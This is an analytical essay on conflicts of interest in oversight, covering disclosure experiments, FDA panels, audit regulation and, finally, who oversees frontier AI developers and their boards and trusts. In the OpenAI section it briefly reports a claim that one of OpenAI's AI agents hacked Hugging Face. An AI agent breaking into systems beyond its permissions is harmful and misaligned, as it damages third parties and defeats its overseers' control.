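The students in these experiments couldn't refuse their stake, but a doctor can refuse a drug company's fee, and a UMA voter can decide not to bet. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, found that disclosure had the opposite effect when people could refuse the stake.

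Advisers in their experiments knew how many dots in a large grid were filled. Listeners saw only a small corner of it and earned $5 for a guess within 10 of the right number. In the first experiment, every adviser earned $5 if his listener guessed too high and $10 if the guess was at least 100 too high. Disclosure backfired, as in the earlier studies, with advice averaging 92 dots too high with disclosure and 29 without.

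In the second experiment, advisers could choose between a chance of $10 if the listener guessed high and $5 if the listener guessed accurately. 63% of advisers chose the first option when the listener would not learn of their choice, but only 33% did when the listener would. With disclosure, the average advice was 8 dots too high, compared with 62 without it, and the share of listeners who guessed correctly rose from 14% to 35%.

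The improvement came from advisers who refused the stake. Among those who accepted it, advice was about as biased with disclosure as without, though the numbers were small. In a third experiment, 39% of advisers took the stake when there was no disclosure, 16% when disclosure was mandatory and 23% when they could choose whether to disclose. Listeners in the last group learned if their adviser had chosen not to disclose, which made silence look suspicious.

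Something similar seems to have happened in Massachusetts, which in 2009 introduced public disclosure of drug companies' payments to doctors. Chao and Larkin (2022), in *Regulating Conflicts of Interest in Medicine Through Public Disclosure*, compared prescriptions there with those in other states, using data on 5,730 doctors and 262 drugs. Massachusetts doctors prescribed fewer brand-name drugs after the policy began, and the drop came mostly from those who had prescribed the most.

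Some of the drop came before the state had released any data, so patients and hospitals can't have caused that part by reacting to the data. Doctors may have turned down payments, or prescribed differently, to avoid looking biased. But Massachusetts also restricted some gifts and meals at about the same time, so disclosure may not explain the whole drop.

Other experiments have found that disclosure helps when advisers can build a reputation or when listeners can punish them. Sah has also found that disclosure reduces bias where people expect advisers to put clients first, and can increase it where they expect self-interest. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, object that many of these experiments made dishonesty too obvious. In one, advisers knew a narrow range that contained the true value, and feedback often showed listeners that a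 suggestion had been outside it. In another, listeners who punished bad advice could be sure that the adviser had lied.

Cain was defending his own earlier findings, but the objection is a good one for bodies that give rulings. A UMA voter who bet on "No" in the dispute over Strategy's bitcoin could cite Polymarket's note, and a drug adviser could cite a promising trial. Neither would have to lie, and nobody could easily show that the money made a difference. The objection is weaker against the Massachusetts evidence, because those doctors changed their behavior even though their prescriptions were just as easy to defend.

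Disclosure can also pressure the listener. A patient who learns that his doctor has a stake in a treatment may trust the advice less but follow it anyway, because refusing would look like an accusation. Sah (2023), in *The paradox of disclosure*, calls this the burden of disclosure. Cain and Banker note that people give in less often when they can decide out of the adviser's sight.

Readers seem to discount research heavily when its author has a conflict of interest. In *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025) estimate that people value such a paper at 61% of what they would otherwise. But disclosure doesn't show which of these papers money has influenced. If readers discount them all equally, an honest author with a conflict loses as much credibility as a biased one and has less reason to stay honest.

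The benefit to researchers is less doubtful. Pham-Kanter's study of FDA votes, for example, depended on members' declarations of their ties.

### Fewer conflicted members on FDA committees

In 2007 Congress tried to keep more people with financial interests off the FDA's advisory committees. According to the FDA, the new law barred members from taking part in meetings that might affect their own finances or their immediate family's. The agency could waive the ban if a committee needed a member's expertise, but the law capped the number of waivers each year.

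The law lowered the cap on the share of members with waivers each year until fiscal 2012, when it reached 75% of the starting rate, according to the text published by the GPO, the government's printer. *FDA User Fee Acts* (2012) puts that year's cap at 11.5%, which implies a starting rate of about 15% and a total cut of about four percentage points.

By then the FDA was struggling to fill its committees. Vacancies reached 24% of seats in fiscal 2012, according to *Conflict of Interest Reform* in Pink Sheet, a trade publication on drug regulation. Congress dropped the caps that year, partly out of concern that vacancies would slow drug approvals. The FDA still had to exclude members with conflicts or grant them waivers, and Pink Sheet doubted that the agency's practice would change much.

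FDA officials, who were in a good position to know, blamed strict conflict rules for their difficulty in recruiting. But the vacancy rate in the last year of the caps doesn't show how many seats would have been empty without them. Scientists also turn down committee work for other reasons, such as lack of time, and agencies can be slow to appoint people. GAO examined how the FDA recruited its advisers before the law took effect, but considered it too soon to assess the law.

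Vacancies can even work against the purpose of such a rule by raising the share of interested members. Two interested members make up 13% of a full 15-person committee. If 24% of the seats are empty, the same two make up about 18% of the remaining members, unless the FDA brings in temporary members.

The effect on votes is harder to establish because Pham-Kanter's main results combine votes from before and after the change. The best clue is still the recount by Lurie and colleagues, in which removing members with ties never changed the overall result. If that holds for later years, the caps probably changed few recommendations.

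Recusal would have mattered far more on the peptide panel of July 2026, where the six sellers decided the result. But the health secretary's office had nominated them, and the department said they had passed its ethics review. The strictness of a recusal rule depends on the officials who decide what counts as a conflict. Such rules work best when only a few panel members have conflicts and somebody else chose the panel fairly.

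### Auditors who inspected one another

US financial auditing allows a comparison of self-regulation and public inspection in the same industry. Before 2002, accounting firms reviewed one another's work under a program run by their professional association. The firm under review normally chose and paid its reviewer, so it had the same power over the reviewer as the factories in Gujarat had over their auditors.

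Regulators had tried disclosure first. By 2000, many accounting firms earned more from consulting than from auditing, and an auditor who criticized a client's accounts could lose both kinds of work. The SEC made audit firms reveal how much a client paid them and for what, according to Cain's dissertation. The energy company Enron went bankrupt the next year, after admitting it had overstated its profits by hundreds of millions of dollars. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had neither corrected nor exposed the errors. Some of the false accounts predated the rule, so Enron isn't a fair test of it, but the rule didn't expose the problem in time.

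After the bankruptcies of Enron and the telephone company WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002. The board inspects the firms that audit public companies and can punish them. It answers to the SEC, and accountants hold two of its five seats. Public companies and brokers fund it through compulsory fees, so an audit firm can't switch to a more lenient inspector.

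Peer review of audit firms was more informative than its reputation suggests. Hilary and Lennox (2005), in *The credibility of self-regulation*, found that firms gained clients after a clean opinion from their reviewers and lost clients after a critical one, so clients evidently considered the opinions a guide to quality. The PCAOB seems to have agreed. Lennox and Pittman found that it used the old peer reviews to decide which weaker firms to target in its first round of inspections.

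Lennox and Pittman (2010), in *Auditing the auditors*, found that companies didn't treat the public board's reports as a useful signal of an auditor's quality. Peer reviews continued in a narrower form and became less informative. Lennox and Pittman concluded that people knew less about the quality of audit firms under the new system than under the old one.

The main reason is that the board keeps some information private. A peer reviewer gave an overall opinion on a firm's quality controls. The PCAOB lists faults it has found in particular audits but gives no overall grade, and by law its criticisms of a firm's quality controls stay secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year. Lennox and Pittman traced most of the value of the old peer reviews to the kind of information the board doesn't publish.

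This secrecy makes the reports less useful to clients, but it gives a firm a strong reason to fix its faults quickly. INPO's confidential ratings of nuclear plants worked similarly. In an earlier version of their study, based on 483 inspection reports, Lennox and Pittman concluded that the PCAOB was helping auditors to improve.

Stock market investors reacted more strongly to companies' earnings news after public inspections began, which suggests they trusted audited figures more. Almost half of the small audit firms also left the US market. If these were mostly the weaker firms, average audit quality would have risen even if no remaining auditor had improved.

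The case for public inspection is good but not conclusive. The law that created the board also stopped auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audited, and it made chief executives vouch for their companies' accounts. Auditors had also just watched Andersen collapse. Any of these could have made auditors more careful, and a comparison of audits before and after 2002 can't separate their effects from the effect of inspection.

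### Supervision that politicians can weaken

The board's independence from accountants doesn't protect it from Congress or the SEC. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and handed its duties to the SEC, but the Senate's version left the provision out.

The changes in 2026 have come from the board itself. In June its chair, Demetrios Logothetis, outlined a plan to revamp its inspections, according to *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections* (Cohn, 2026). The same month, the board proposed to rescind some of the quality-control rules it had adopted in 2024, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. One of these rules required the largest audit firms to have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls. In August the board was also preparing to close the office that represented investors,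 according to *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026).

It isn't clear that audits will get worse as a result. The audit firm would presumably have paid the outside expert who evaluated it, so the rule might have added another evaluator with a conflict of interest. The board has also kept its enforcement staff, which it divided into five specialized units in November, according to *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division* (Bramwell, 2026). The number and severity of its cases over the next few years will be better evidence than this reorganization. But audit firms have more reason than investors to follow such changes closely, because the firms bear the cost of strict inspections directly, while each investor gains only a little from them.

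### When firms keep their promises to police themselves

Governments can't inspect everything, so many regulators also rely on companies to police themselves. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examines when companies that promise to do this follow through, using data from 1993 to 2003 on US industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act.

Plants were more likely to keep their promises when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to keep promises made without an explicit threat of sanctions. A plant manager who promises reform because a regulator has threatened him may mainly want to end the regulator's scrutiny.

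This does not necessarily contradict the DeMarzo model, in which the threat of government action makes a self-regulator stricter, because that model assumes close surveillance from the start.

Short and Toffel's results are associations, and regulators don't choose their targets at random. They tend to threaten companies they already distrust, which could make threats look less effective than they are. This selection probably makes the surveillance result more convincing. If regulators inspect bad plants more, heavily inspected plants should have kept fewer promises, but they kept more.

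Plants with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to follow through on their promises to police themselves. Short and Toffel conclude that self-policing can add to ordinary enforcement but can't replace it. A regulator with few inspectors might therefore trust the promises of companies with good records and spend its time on the others, as the PCAOB did when it began with the auditors whose peers had criticized them.

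## What is lost when interested parties are kept out?

Recusal and outside inspection take decisions away from people with a stake in them, but those people often know the most about the issue. The UMA voter known as Scout used this argument to defend his own betting.

Scout sat on the voting committee of UMA.rocks, a startup that pools token holders' votes. The committee decides by majority, according to Polymarket Guide's *Exclusive Interview*, and ReadOn puts the group's share of the vote in recent disputes at about 8%. UMA.rocks removed Scout in 2026, though he denied wrongdoing. Chepkova reports that he told the Wall Street Journal the alternative to traders like him was "morons with no conflict of interest," and that he saw no good middle ground.

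Scout is right that a bet gives a voter a reason to study the question, but that reason is strongest before he bets. Afterward, unless he is willing to sell, he gains more from finding arguments for his own side than from learning that he was wrong.

His defense also fits badly with the one UMA's founder gave Devor. If bettors' votes really made no difference to the rulings, they can't have made the rulings more accurate. Bettors could have helped only by posting evidence and arguing on Discord, which they can do without voting.

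Paying voters to check the evidence may be a middle ground, and Liu and colleagues' simulation suggests it would usually be cheap. The founder of UMA.rocks seems more concerned about conflicts of interest than Scout is, and told Polymarket Guide that he eventually plans to leave the committee to avoid them.

### Why constitutions let people judge their own cases

In *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*, Vermeule (2012) makes a much more careful case for tolerating interested judges. He calls the maxim against judging one's own case a "misleading half-truth" and points out that American law often ignores it. Members of Congress set their own salaries, many state legislators draw the districts they run in, and federal agencies write rules, bring cases under them and then judge those cases.

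Sometimes nobody impartial is available. Someone must make the final decision about the limits of government power, so if courts may not rule on their own limits, legislatures will rule on theirs. In other cases an impartial judge is available, but using one means giving up something else, most obviously money. Local tennis tournaments, for example, often have no referees in the early rounds, so players call the balls on their own side of the net.

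Excluding interested parties also loses expertise. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), a doctor objected that the same state board would both investigate and judge him. The U.S. Supreme Court allowed the arrangement, reasoning that a ban on it would upset too many procedures that worked well. Vermeule adds that people with a stake have the most reason to learn the facts, so excluding them tends to leave a less informed panel.

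Keeping interested parties out can also reduce their independence. At the convention that wrote the US Constitution in 1787, James Madison thought it would be "indecent" for legislators to set their own pay. But if the states paid them, the states could control them, as Alexander Hamilton warned: "Those who pay are the masters of those who are paid." Madison suggested tying salaries to the price of wheat or some other commodity. The convention instead let Congress set its own pay by law. Several delegates thought the risk was low, and one of them, Roger Sherman, expected legislators to pay themselves too little.

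The last cost Vermeule lists is a loss of what he calls energy, the willingness to act at all. A self-interested official may do something useful that a disinterested one wouldn't bother to. Similarly, a manufacturer might find a real defect in a rival's product because he badly wants to find one.

These are good reasons not to treat the maxim as absolute, but they are weaker when the stake is money. The doctor in *Withrow* objected to the board's double role, not to any profit its members would make. Two years earlier, the same court agreed that Alabama's optometrists couldn't judge competitors whose patients they stood to gain. Vermeule himself doubts that federal judges need to decide lawsuits about their own salaries.

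He also emphasizes substitute protections, which limit the damage an interested judge can do without removing the judge. For example, each house of Congress can expel its own members, but only by a two-thirds vote. Voters can see what legislators pay themselves and can vote them out. Anonymous token voters and a food company's private safety panel face no comparable check.

### When interested parties bring out the facts

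Vermeule's point about expertise matters only if interested parties share what they know. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) works out when they will. It assumes that the listener can verify whatever they reveal, so they can hide facts but can't invent them.

Suppose a manufacturer has evidence about whether its product is safe, and a listener knows that the evidence exists and that the manufacturer wants a favorable verdict. A manufacturer whose evidence puts the chance of safety at 90% will show it, so the listener takes silence to mean something worse. A manufacturer with evidence for 80% then does better by showing it than by staying silent, as does one with 70%, and so on down. Only a manufacturer with the worst possible evidence gains nothing by showing it, so the listener can infer from silence that the evidence is the worst possible.

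This reasoning fails if the manufacturer might have no evidence, because silence could then be innocent. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, give a formula for what a rational listener should believe after hearing nothing. Suppose the evidence, if there is any, is equally likely to put the chance of safety anywhere from 0% to 100%. If the manufacturer has no evidence one time in five, the formula implies that it will hide any evidence that puts the chance of safety below about 31%. If it has none half the time, the cutoff rises to 41%. A regulator can therefore learn a lot just by making sure everyone knows which tests a company has run.

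A skeptical listener may not need competing informants, but one who is naive or doesn't know what evidence to expect may need a second party with opposite interests. As Gentzkow and Kamenica summarize Milgrom and Roberts's condition, all the information is revealed if, whatever the truth is, somebody wants it known. A competitor with access to the manufacturer's tests would supply the bad results that the manufacturer left out. Milgrom and Roberts found that in less favorable settings the listener needs both competition and skepticism.

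Opposing interests matter more when advisers cannot prove their claims. The dissertation *Strategic Communication Games* studies advisers who can say whatever they like about a question with two dimensions. In its model, they can be relied on to reveal everything they know only if they want to push the decision in opposite directions.

Kartik and colleagues found that adding a second informed party can leave a listener worse off, even if the two parties want opposite verdicts. This can happen when revealing evidence costs more than hiding it, because of lawyers' fees or lost trade secrets. A party may then stay silent and count on the other side's evidence to correct the listener's suspicions. When hiding evidence costs more, the effect reverses. A party that expects the other side to expose it anyway gains less from silence, so it reveals more.

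Fines are one way to make hiding information costly. Kartik and colleagues cite the $70 million that US regulators fined Honda in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims.

### Why two advocates may search harder than one investigator

Often somebody has to go and find the evidence. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why a decision maker might prefer to have two partisans do this rather than one neutral investigator.

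Here is a simple version of their argument, with invented numbers. A regulator may tighten a rule, loosen it or leave it alone. Searching for evidence for one side costs $1,000 in effort and succeeds 30% of the time, and the same is true for the other side. If the searches find nothing, or find evidence on both sides, the rule stays as it is. The regulator can't see how hard anyone searched, so it pays a bonus only if the evidence changes the rule.

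An investigator who searches for evidence on one side has a 30% chance of earning the bonus. Searching on both sides raises the chance only to 42% (2 × 0.3 × 0.7), because the second piece of evidence may cancel the first. The bonus has to be about $8,300 for the extra 12 percentage points to justify the second search, which takes $1,000 of work. On average, the regulator then pays $3,500 for $2,000 of work.

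Now suppose the regulator hires two advocates, one who earns a bonus only if the rule gets tighter and the other only if it gets looser. Each has a 21% chance of winning (0.3 × 0.7) if he searches and none if he doesn't. A bonus of about $4,800 is enough to get each to search, and the regulator pays $2,000 in total on average.

The difference grows as evidence gets easier to find. If each search succeeded half the time, a second search wouldn't improve the single investigator's chances of earning the bonus, so no bonus of this kind would make him do it. An investigator who had found evidence on both sides would also be tempted to hide the evidence for one of them.

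*Partisan Advocates* extends the model to let the regulator pay for evidence instead of results, and still finds that partisans cost less to hire than impartial experts. *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* models an arbitrator and similarly finds that he does better by hearing two opposed parties than by investigating alone, even if he is on average as well informed as they are.

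In other models, fewer advocates can be better. *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*, by Kartik, Lee and Suen, presents a model in which each expert does less research when others do more. The decision maker may then prefer to consult a single biased expert even when one with the opposite bias is available.

The two sides also need comparable resources. In *Information Gatekeepers*, Brocas, Carrillo and Palfrey had people in a laboratory buy evidence to sway a decision maker. In their theory, when evidence becomes more expensive for one side, that side collects less and its opponent collects more. The participants behaved much as predicted, making mistakes about 15% of the time. A consumer group with two employees may therefore struggle to counter a large company, even if both take part in the same hearing.

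All these models have something in common that weakens them as a defense of Scout. The interested parties supply information, and someone else decides.

### A panel of nine

Letting interested parties vote is riskier than letting them testify, but a few biased experts may still be better than a panel of ignorant outsiders. If nine disinterested outsiders vote on whether an unsafe product is safe, and each is right 60% of the time, the majority will be right about 73% of the time.

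Suppose nine experts replace them, each of whom would be right 90% of the time, except that three have a stake and always vote "safe." If the right answer is "unsafe," at least five of the other six must vote for it, which happens about 89% of the time (0.9⁶ + 6 × 0.9⁵ × 0.1). The experts therefore do better than the group they replaced, despite the bias. But if four members always vote "safe," the remaining five must all be right, which happens only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). With a fifth such member, the panel could not reach the right answer.

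| Who votes, when the product is unsafe | Panel is right |
|---|---|
| Nine outsiders | 73% |
| Six neutral experts and three who always vote "safe" | 89% |
| Five neutral experts and four who always vote "safe" | 59% |
| Five neutral experts, two who always vote "safe" and two who always vote "unsafe" | 99% |
| Five neutral experts only | 99% |

The last two rows are the most useful. Four interested members who split evenly don't harm the result, because their votes cancel and the neutral experts decide. Removing the interested members' votes works equally well, and they could still tell the panel what they know.

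A higher threshold also helps, much like the two-thirds rule for expelling members of Congress. If declaring the product safe takes six votes, the panel with four biased members avoids a false approval 92% of the time instead of 59%. It would still approve a safe product almost every time.

The calculation assumes that members' errors are independent, which is unlikely if they all read the same company's data. If all nine outsiders always voted alike, they would be right only 60% of the time. Complete agreement among the other five members would help the panel with four biased members, because the five would outvote the four whenever they were right, which is 90% of the time. The result also depends on how good the experts are. If each were right 80% of the time, the panel with three biased members would be right 66% of the time, which is worse than the outsiders.

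The example also leaves out the safe products that a panel wrongly rejects. The panel with four biased members almost never rejects a safe product, while the outsiders reject 27% of them. If half of all products were safe, the biased panel would be right about 80% of the time, compared with 73% for the outsiders. But nearly all of its mistakes would put an unsafe product on the market. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much worse it is to approve an unsafe product than to reject a safe one.

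### Which stakes do AI developers have?

Parties whose interests conflict can check one another, but when they share an interest, their biases add up. The FDA evidence on panel members tied to several firms is too uncertain to show how well conflicting interests work as a check in practice. Whether interests conflict still matters a great deal for AI developers, who are opposed on some questions and aligned on others.

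When a developer decides whether to release its own model, its executives, investors and employees with shares mostly have the same stake. They earn money sooner if the model is released. They could lose money if it caused an obvious disaster, so they have some reason for caution, but some of the harm would fall on other people.

A rival developer would gain if another company's model were delayed, so it has a reason to look for dangers that the company missed. It could provide good evidence if it had access to the model, but the company has sound commercial reasons to refuse. The rival would still be a poor judge of whether to delay the model, because it would profit from a delay even if the model were harmless.

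Developers might instead take turns judging one another's models, but then their interests may no longer conflict. Vermeule notes that tennis players have some reason to call the lines fairly because each can retaliate against the other, though this restraint tends to break down near the end of a match. Developers could return each other's leniency, because going easy on a dangerous model mostly hurts people outside the industry, whereas a bad call in tennis hurts the opponent.

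A common safety standard gives developers a shared stake in keeping costs down. They may still disagree about details, since each would like the standard to resemble its current practices. A company that has spent heavily on safety might even want strict rules, and all of them might fear, as nuclear utilities did, an accident that discredited the whole industry. But if the proposed standard is too weak, the group may include no developer that would profit from saying so. Insurers, business customers and people at risk of harm have a better reason to object, if they can see the evidence.

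Rules that burden new entrants are the clearest case of a shared stake, because every established developer can gain from them. The companies with the most to lose may not exist yet. The plastic conduit maker Carlon lost its vote, but it could argue its case and find 390 supporters, which a company that hasn't been founded can't do. Smaller developers and groups that represent them can partly stand in for future entrants, as the EU-funded Small Business Standards does on Europe's AI standards committee.

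However, institutions with opposed interests may still fail to check each other. Madison hoped that ambitious officials in rival branches of government would restrain each other, but Vermeule objects that officials often pursue their own or their party's interests instead of their institution's. Similarly, a rival company's expert might judge a developer leniently because he hopes to work for it.

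### Why not pay neutral experts more?

Scout's choice and Vermeule's trade-off between expertise and impartiality seem easier to avoid if money can buy neutral experts. An engineer who leaves an AI company and sells his shares loses most of his financial stake at once but keeps his knowledge. Some good engineers will presumably make that move for a high enough salary. The auditors in Gujarat became far more honest when they were paid enough to do the work properly, although the factories also lost the power to choose them.

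This is a strong reply, but money doesn't solve everything. Measuring soot is an ordinary skill, whereas an engineer's knowledge of the newest AI systems may go out of date soon after he leaves the company that builds them, and he may hope to return there. He would also need the company's consent or legal power to see its internal test results, whatever his salary.

A secure salary also gives a neutral expert little reason to search hard. Dewatripont and Tirole's advocates are meant to solve that problem, but the argument for them is about hiring cheaply, and a regulator could reasonably pay much more for neutral experts if one false approval would cost the public far more than their salaries. It could also have neutral experts decide after hearing arguments from interested parties on both sides, much as FDA drug committees already hear from a drug's sponsor.

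## What do those who judge AI models today stand to gain?

Frontier developers hire, fund or at least give access to almost everyone who examines their models before release. Their own boards oversee them, and outside evaluators test models through access the developers provide. Six companies have promised the White House that they will also hire auditors. Several of the largest developers fund an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. American and British government testers take no fees from developers, but they too have relied on access that developers grant voluntarily.

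| Body | Who chooses the people | Whose money is involved | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors under the White House accord | Apparently each company | Apparently each company's | No |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The OpenAI Foundation | The Foundation owns a large share of OpenAI | Yes |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Its own trustees | Trustees should own no Anthropic shares | Only through the directors it elects |
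| METR, an outside evaluator | METR | Donors', plus free access and computing from developers | No |
| Frontier Model Forum | Its member companies | Its members' | No |
| American and British government testers | Their governments | Taxpayers' | No |

### Who will audit the companies that signed the accord?

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred term for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that the accord asks of each company:

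- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behavior during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who also assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

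Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the companies' leaders had drafted the accord's principles (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Under the accord, the signers will "meet regularly to establish standards and best practices" (quoted in Singh, 2026, *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives*). The companies will therefore probably write the detailed rules too.

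The accord calls for each company to "partner" with an auditor but doesn't specify who picks and pays the auditor. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord also doesn't define who is qualified to do the work, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. The White House was more specific in a December 3 statement that the companies had agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by December 31, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. If each company hires the auditor, it presumably also makes the choice and pays the fee, as the factories in Gujarat did.

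The accord names no auditors, according to Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026), and press accounts of the December statement don't name any either. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026) lists the other deadlines: each company must set minimum internal standards for its controls by January 31, 2027, and will "aim" to have its board committee meet by the same day. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

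A company could thus hire its auditor a month before it has any standards to audit. It might well ask the auditor to help write them, though Desai warns that a firm can't objectively judge controls it helped design. The auditor also assesses only whether the controls work as the company intended, so a company with undemanding controls could pass, much as a certified chemical plant can still pollute heavily.

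Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells this kind of audit, and wants the signers to set minimum qualifications for auditors and require them to disclose conflicts of interest. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), also by someone in the business, argues that rules would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Both writers stand to gain from rules that exclude cheaper competitors, but they are probably right, since price competition left Gujarat's auditors too little money to do the job properly.

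The board committee may be less independent than it sounds. Stock exchange rules generally count directors as independent if they don't work for the company or do significant business with it. They can still own its shares, and American companies usually pay them partly in stock. Zuckerberg said the companies' boards would "independently review" the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Read the deal*). But he controls most of the shareholder votes at Meta, so he can elect and replace the directors who would review the reports there. Such directors may still be more cautious than managers with a product to launch, because a disaster would hurt their reputations and the value of their shares.

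According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the White House announced no way to enforce its safety accord with the developers. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would be "policing each other." Nuclear utilities examine one another, but none of the accord's four layers has AI companies do the same. Instead, the auditor reports to the board of the company it audited.

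The administration argues that the companies understand the technology best. "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models," Trump told reporters. Zuckerberg described the self-policing accord as a start, and its text says the steps may later become law. But NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the companies had already taken or promised some of those steps. The external audit could be a real improvement if the companies choose demanding auditors and give them the access they need.

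A government task force is now tracking the companies' progress. Its chairman is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who gained experience supervising a self-regulator as head of the SEC. One of its vice chairs, Scott Kupor, was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in AI companies. A former job gives an official a stake only if the official kept a financial interest, and federal law generally bars officials from working on matters that would affect their own finances. The task force got the companies to agree to dates, but the pledges remain voluntary.

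### The charity that controls OpenAI

OpenAI began as a charity, and that charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the business. In October 2025, OpenAI turned the business into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose along with profit. The foundation received about 26% of the shares, then worth roughly $130 billion. Microsoft had about 27%, and employees and other investors owned the rest. Share sales since then have probably changed these percentages.

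The OpenAI Foundation appoints and can remove OpenAI's directors, so it oversees a company in which it is also one of the largest shareholders. At the October 2025 valuation, a safety delay that cut OpenAI's value by 1% would have cost the Foundation about $1.3 billion.

The Foundation's directors wouldn't lose that money themselves, because the Foundation is supposed to spend it on causes such as curing diseases. They are in a similar position to the mayor in *Ward v. Monroeville*, whom the U.S. Supreme Court disqualified because his village depended on fines he imposed. In the Foundation's favor, a charity that expects to hold its shares for decades should worry more about a future disaster than an investor who plans to sell next year.

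The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in those states, allowed the reorganization on several conditions. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not the financial interests of shareholders. The Foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee, which can require changes to a model or halt its release even if the model meets the company's own criteria. The committee's chair can't be a director of the company but can attend its board meetings.

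On paper, this is by far the strongest power any of these bodies has, but the people who hold it are not very separate from the company. At the time of the reorganization, the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, was the only Foundation director who wasn't also on the company's board. The committee's other three members served on both boards. Delaware gave the Foundation a year to have at least two directors who served only on its own board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the Foundation's board in September 2026, which may have met the requirement.

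The directors' own finances matter too. Before the reorganization, OpenAI said its independent directors owned no equity in it. But some had businesses that used its technology. Bret Taylor, who chaired both boards after the reorganization, co-founded Sierra, which builds customer-service agents using AI models from OpenAI and others. A business customer's interests aren't identical to an investor's, but a delayed model could cost either of them money.

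The public doesn't know whether the committee has ever stopped a release. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask for delays, but declined to say whether it had ever halted a model or demanded changes. NPR reported that on September 28, 2026, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, but the report didn't mention the committee. The decision shows that the company sometimes accepts a delay, though managers may have made it without the committee.

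Some evidence also suggests that warnings did not get far enough. According to Duball, The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored employees' concerns about cybersecurity months before one of its AI agents hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A committee that has the power to stop a model can use that power well only if managers tell it about such concerns or it has its own way of hearing them.

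Investors can't end the Foundation's control just by voting. The Foundation's power to choose directors comes from a special class of stock, and Delaware law generally requires the holders of a class to approve any change that would take away their rights. The attorneys general also expect notice of major changes to OpenAI's governance.

Investors and employees can exert great pressure on a board even without a vote. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid. The three outside directors who supported the decision had no equity, and no investor had the right to overrule them. But investors pressed for Altman's return, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. He was back in five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

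Many of the employees had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion, and the deal was unlikely to survive a mass departure. They may also have been loyal to Altman or thought the board was wrong, especially since it explained its reasons poorly. Whatever the employees' motives, the directors couldn't make their decision last, although they had no stake and full legal authority. A safety committee that halted an important release might face similar pressure.

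### Anthropic's trustees

Anthropic tried to separate money from oversight more completely than OpenAI, whose foundation has a large financial interest in the company it oversees. In 2023 Anthropic described its Long-Term Benefit Trust as a group of five "financially disinterested" people who would choose some of the company's directors and, eventually, a majority of them. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their successors.

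They also lack its safety committee's power to halt a release. Under the safety policy that Anthropic adopted in October 2024, the chief executive and another executive decided whether a model's safeguards were adequate, and then informed the board and the Trust. Trustees who disagreed could appoint different directors, who could replace the chief executive, but that would take much longer than releasing a model. The Trust is not publicly known to have removed a director over safety.

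From the start, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic explained this in 2023, adding that the required majority would rise as the Trust gained power, and presented the provision as a safeguard in case the experiment went wrong. The provision would also let shareholders limit the powers of trustees whose decisions reduced profits.

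Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public on October 26, 2026, in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the plan creates five classes of common stock, only one of which is for sale. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders will largely run the company "indefinitely" through a special Class F share. Together with employees, the founders can overrule the Trust, which will take charge only once enough of the founders have left.

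On this reading, people with a lot of money at stake can overrule people with none. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that all the company's founders pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which reduces what they personally stand to gain. But someone who plans to donate his shares still has a reason to want them to be worth a lot, as the OpenAI Foundation does.

A good argument for founder control is that it protects the company from its other investors. Public shareholders might object to an expensive safety delay, and the founders could ignore them. The arrangement therefore works well only if the founders are more cautious than the market. If they aren't, it works badly, and the Trust can do little about it while enough founders remain.

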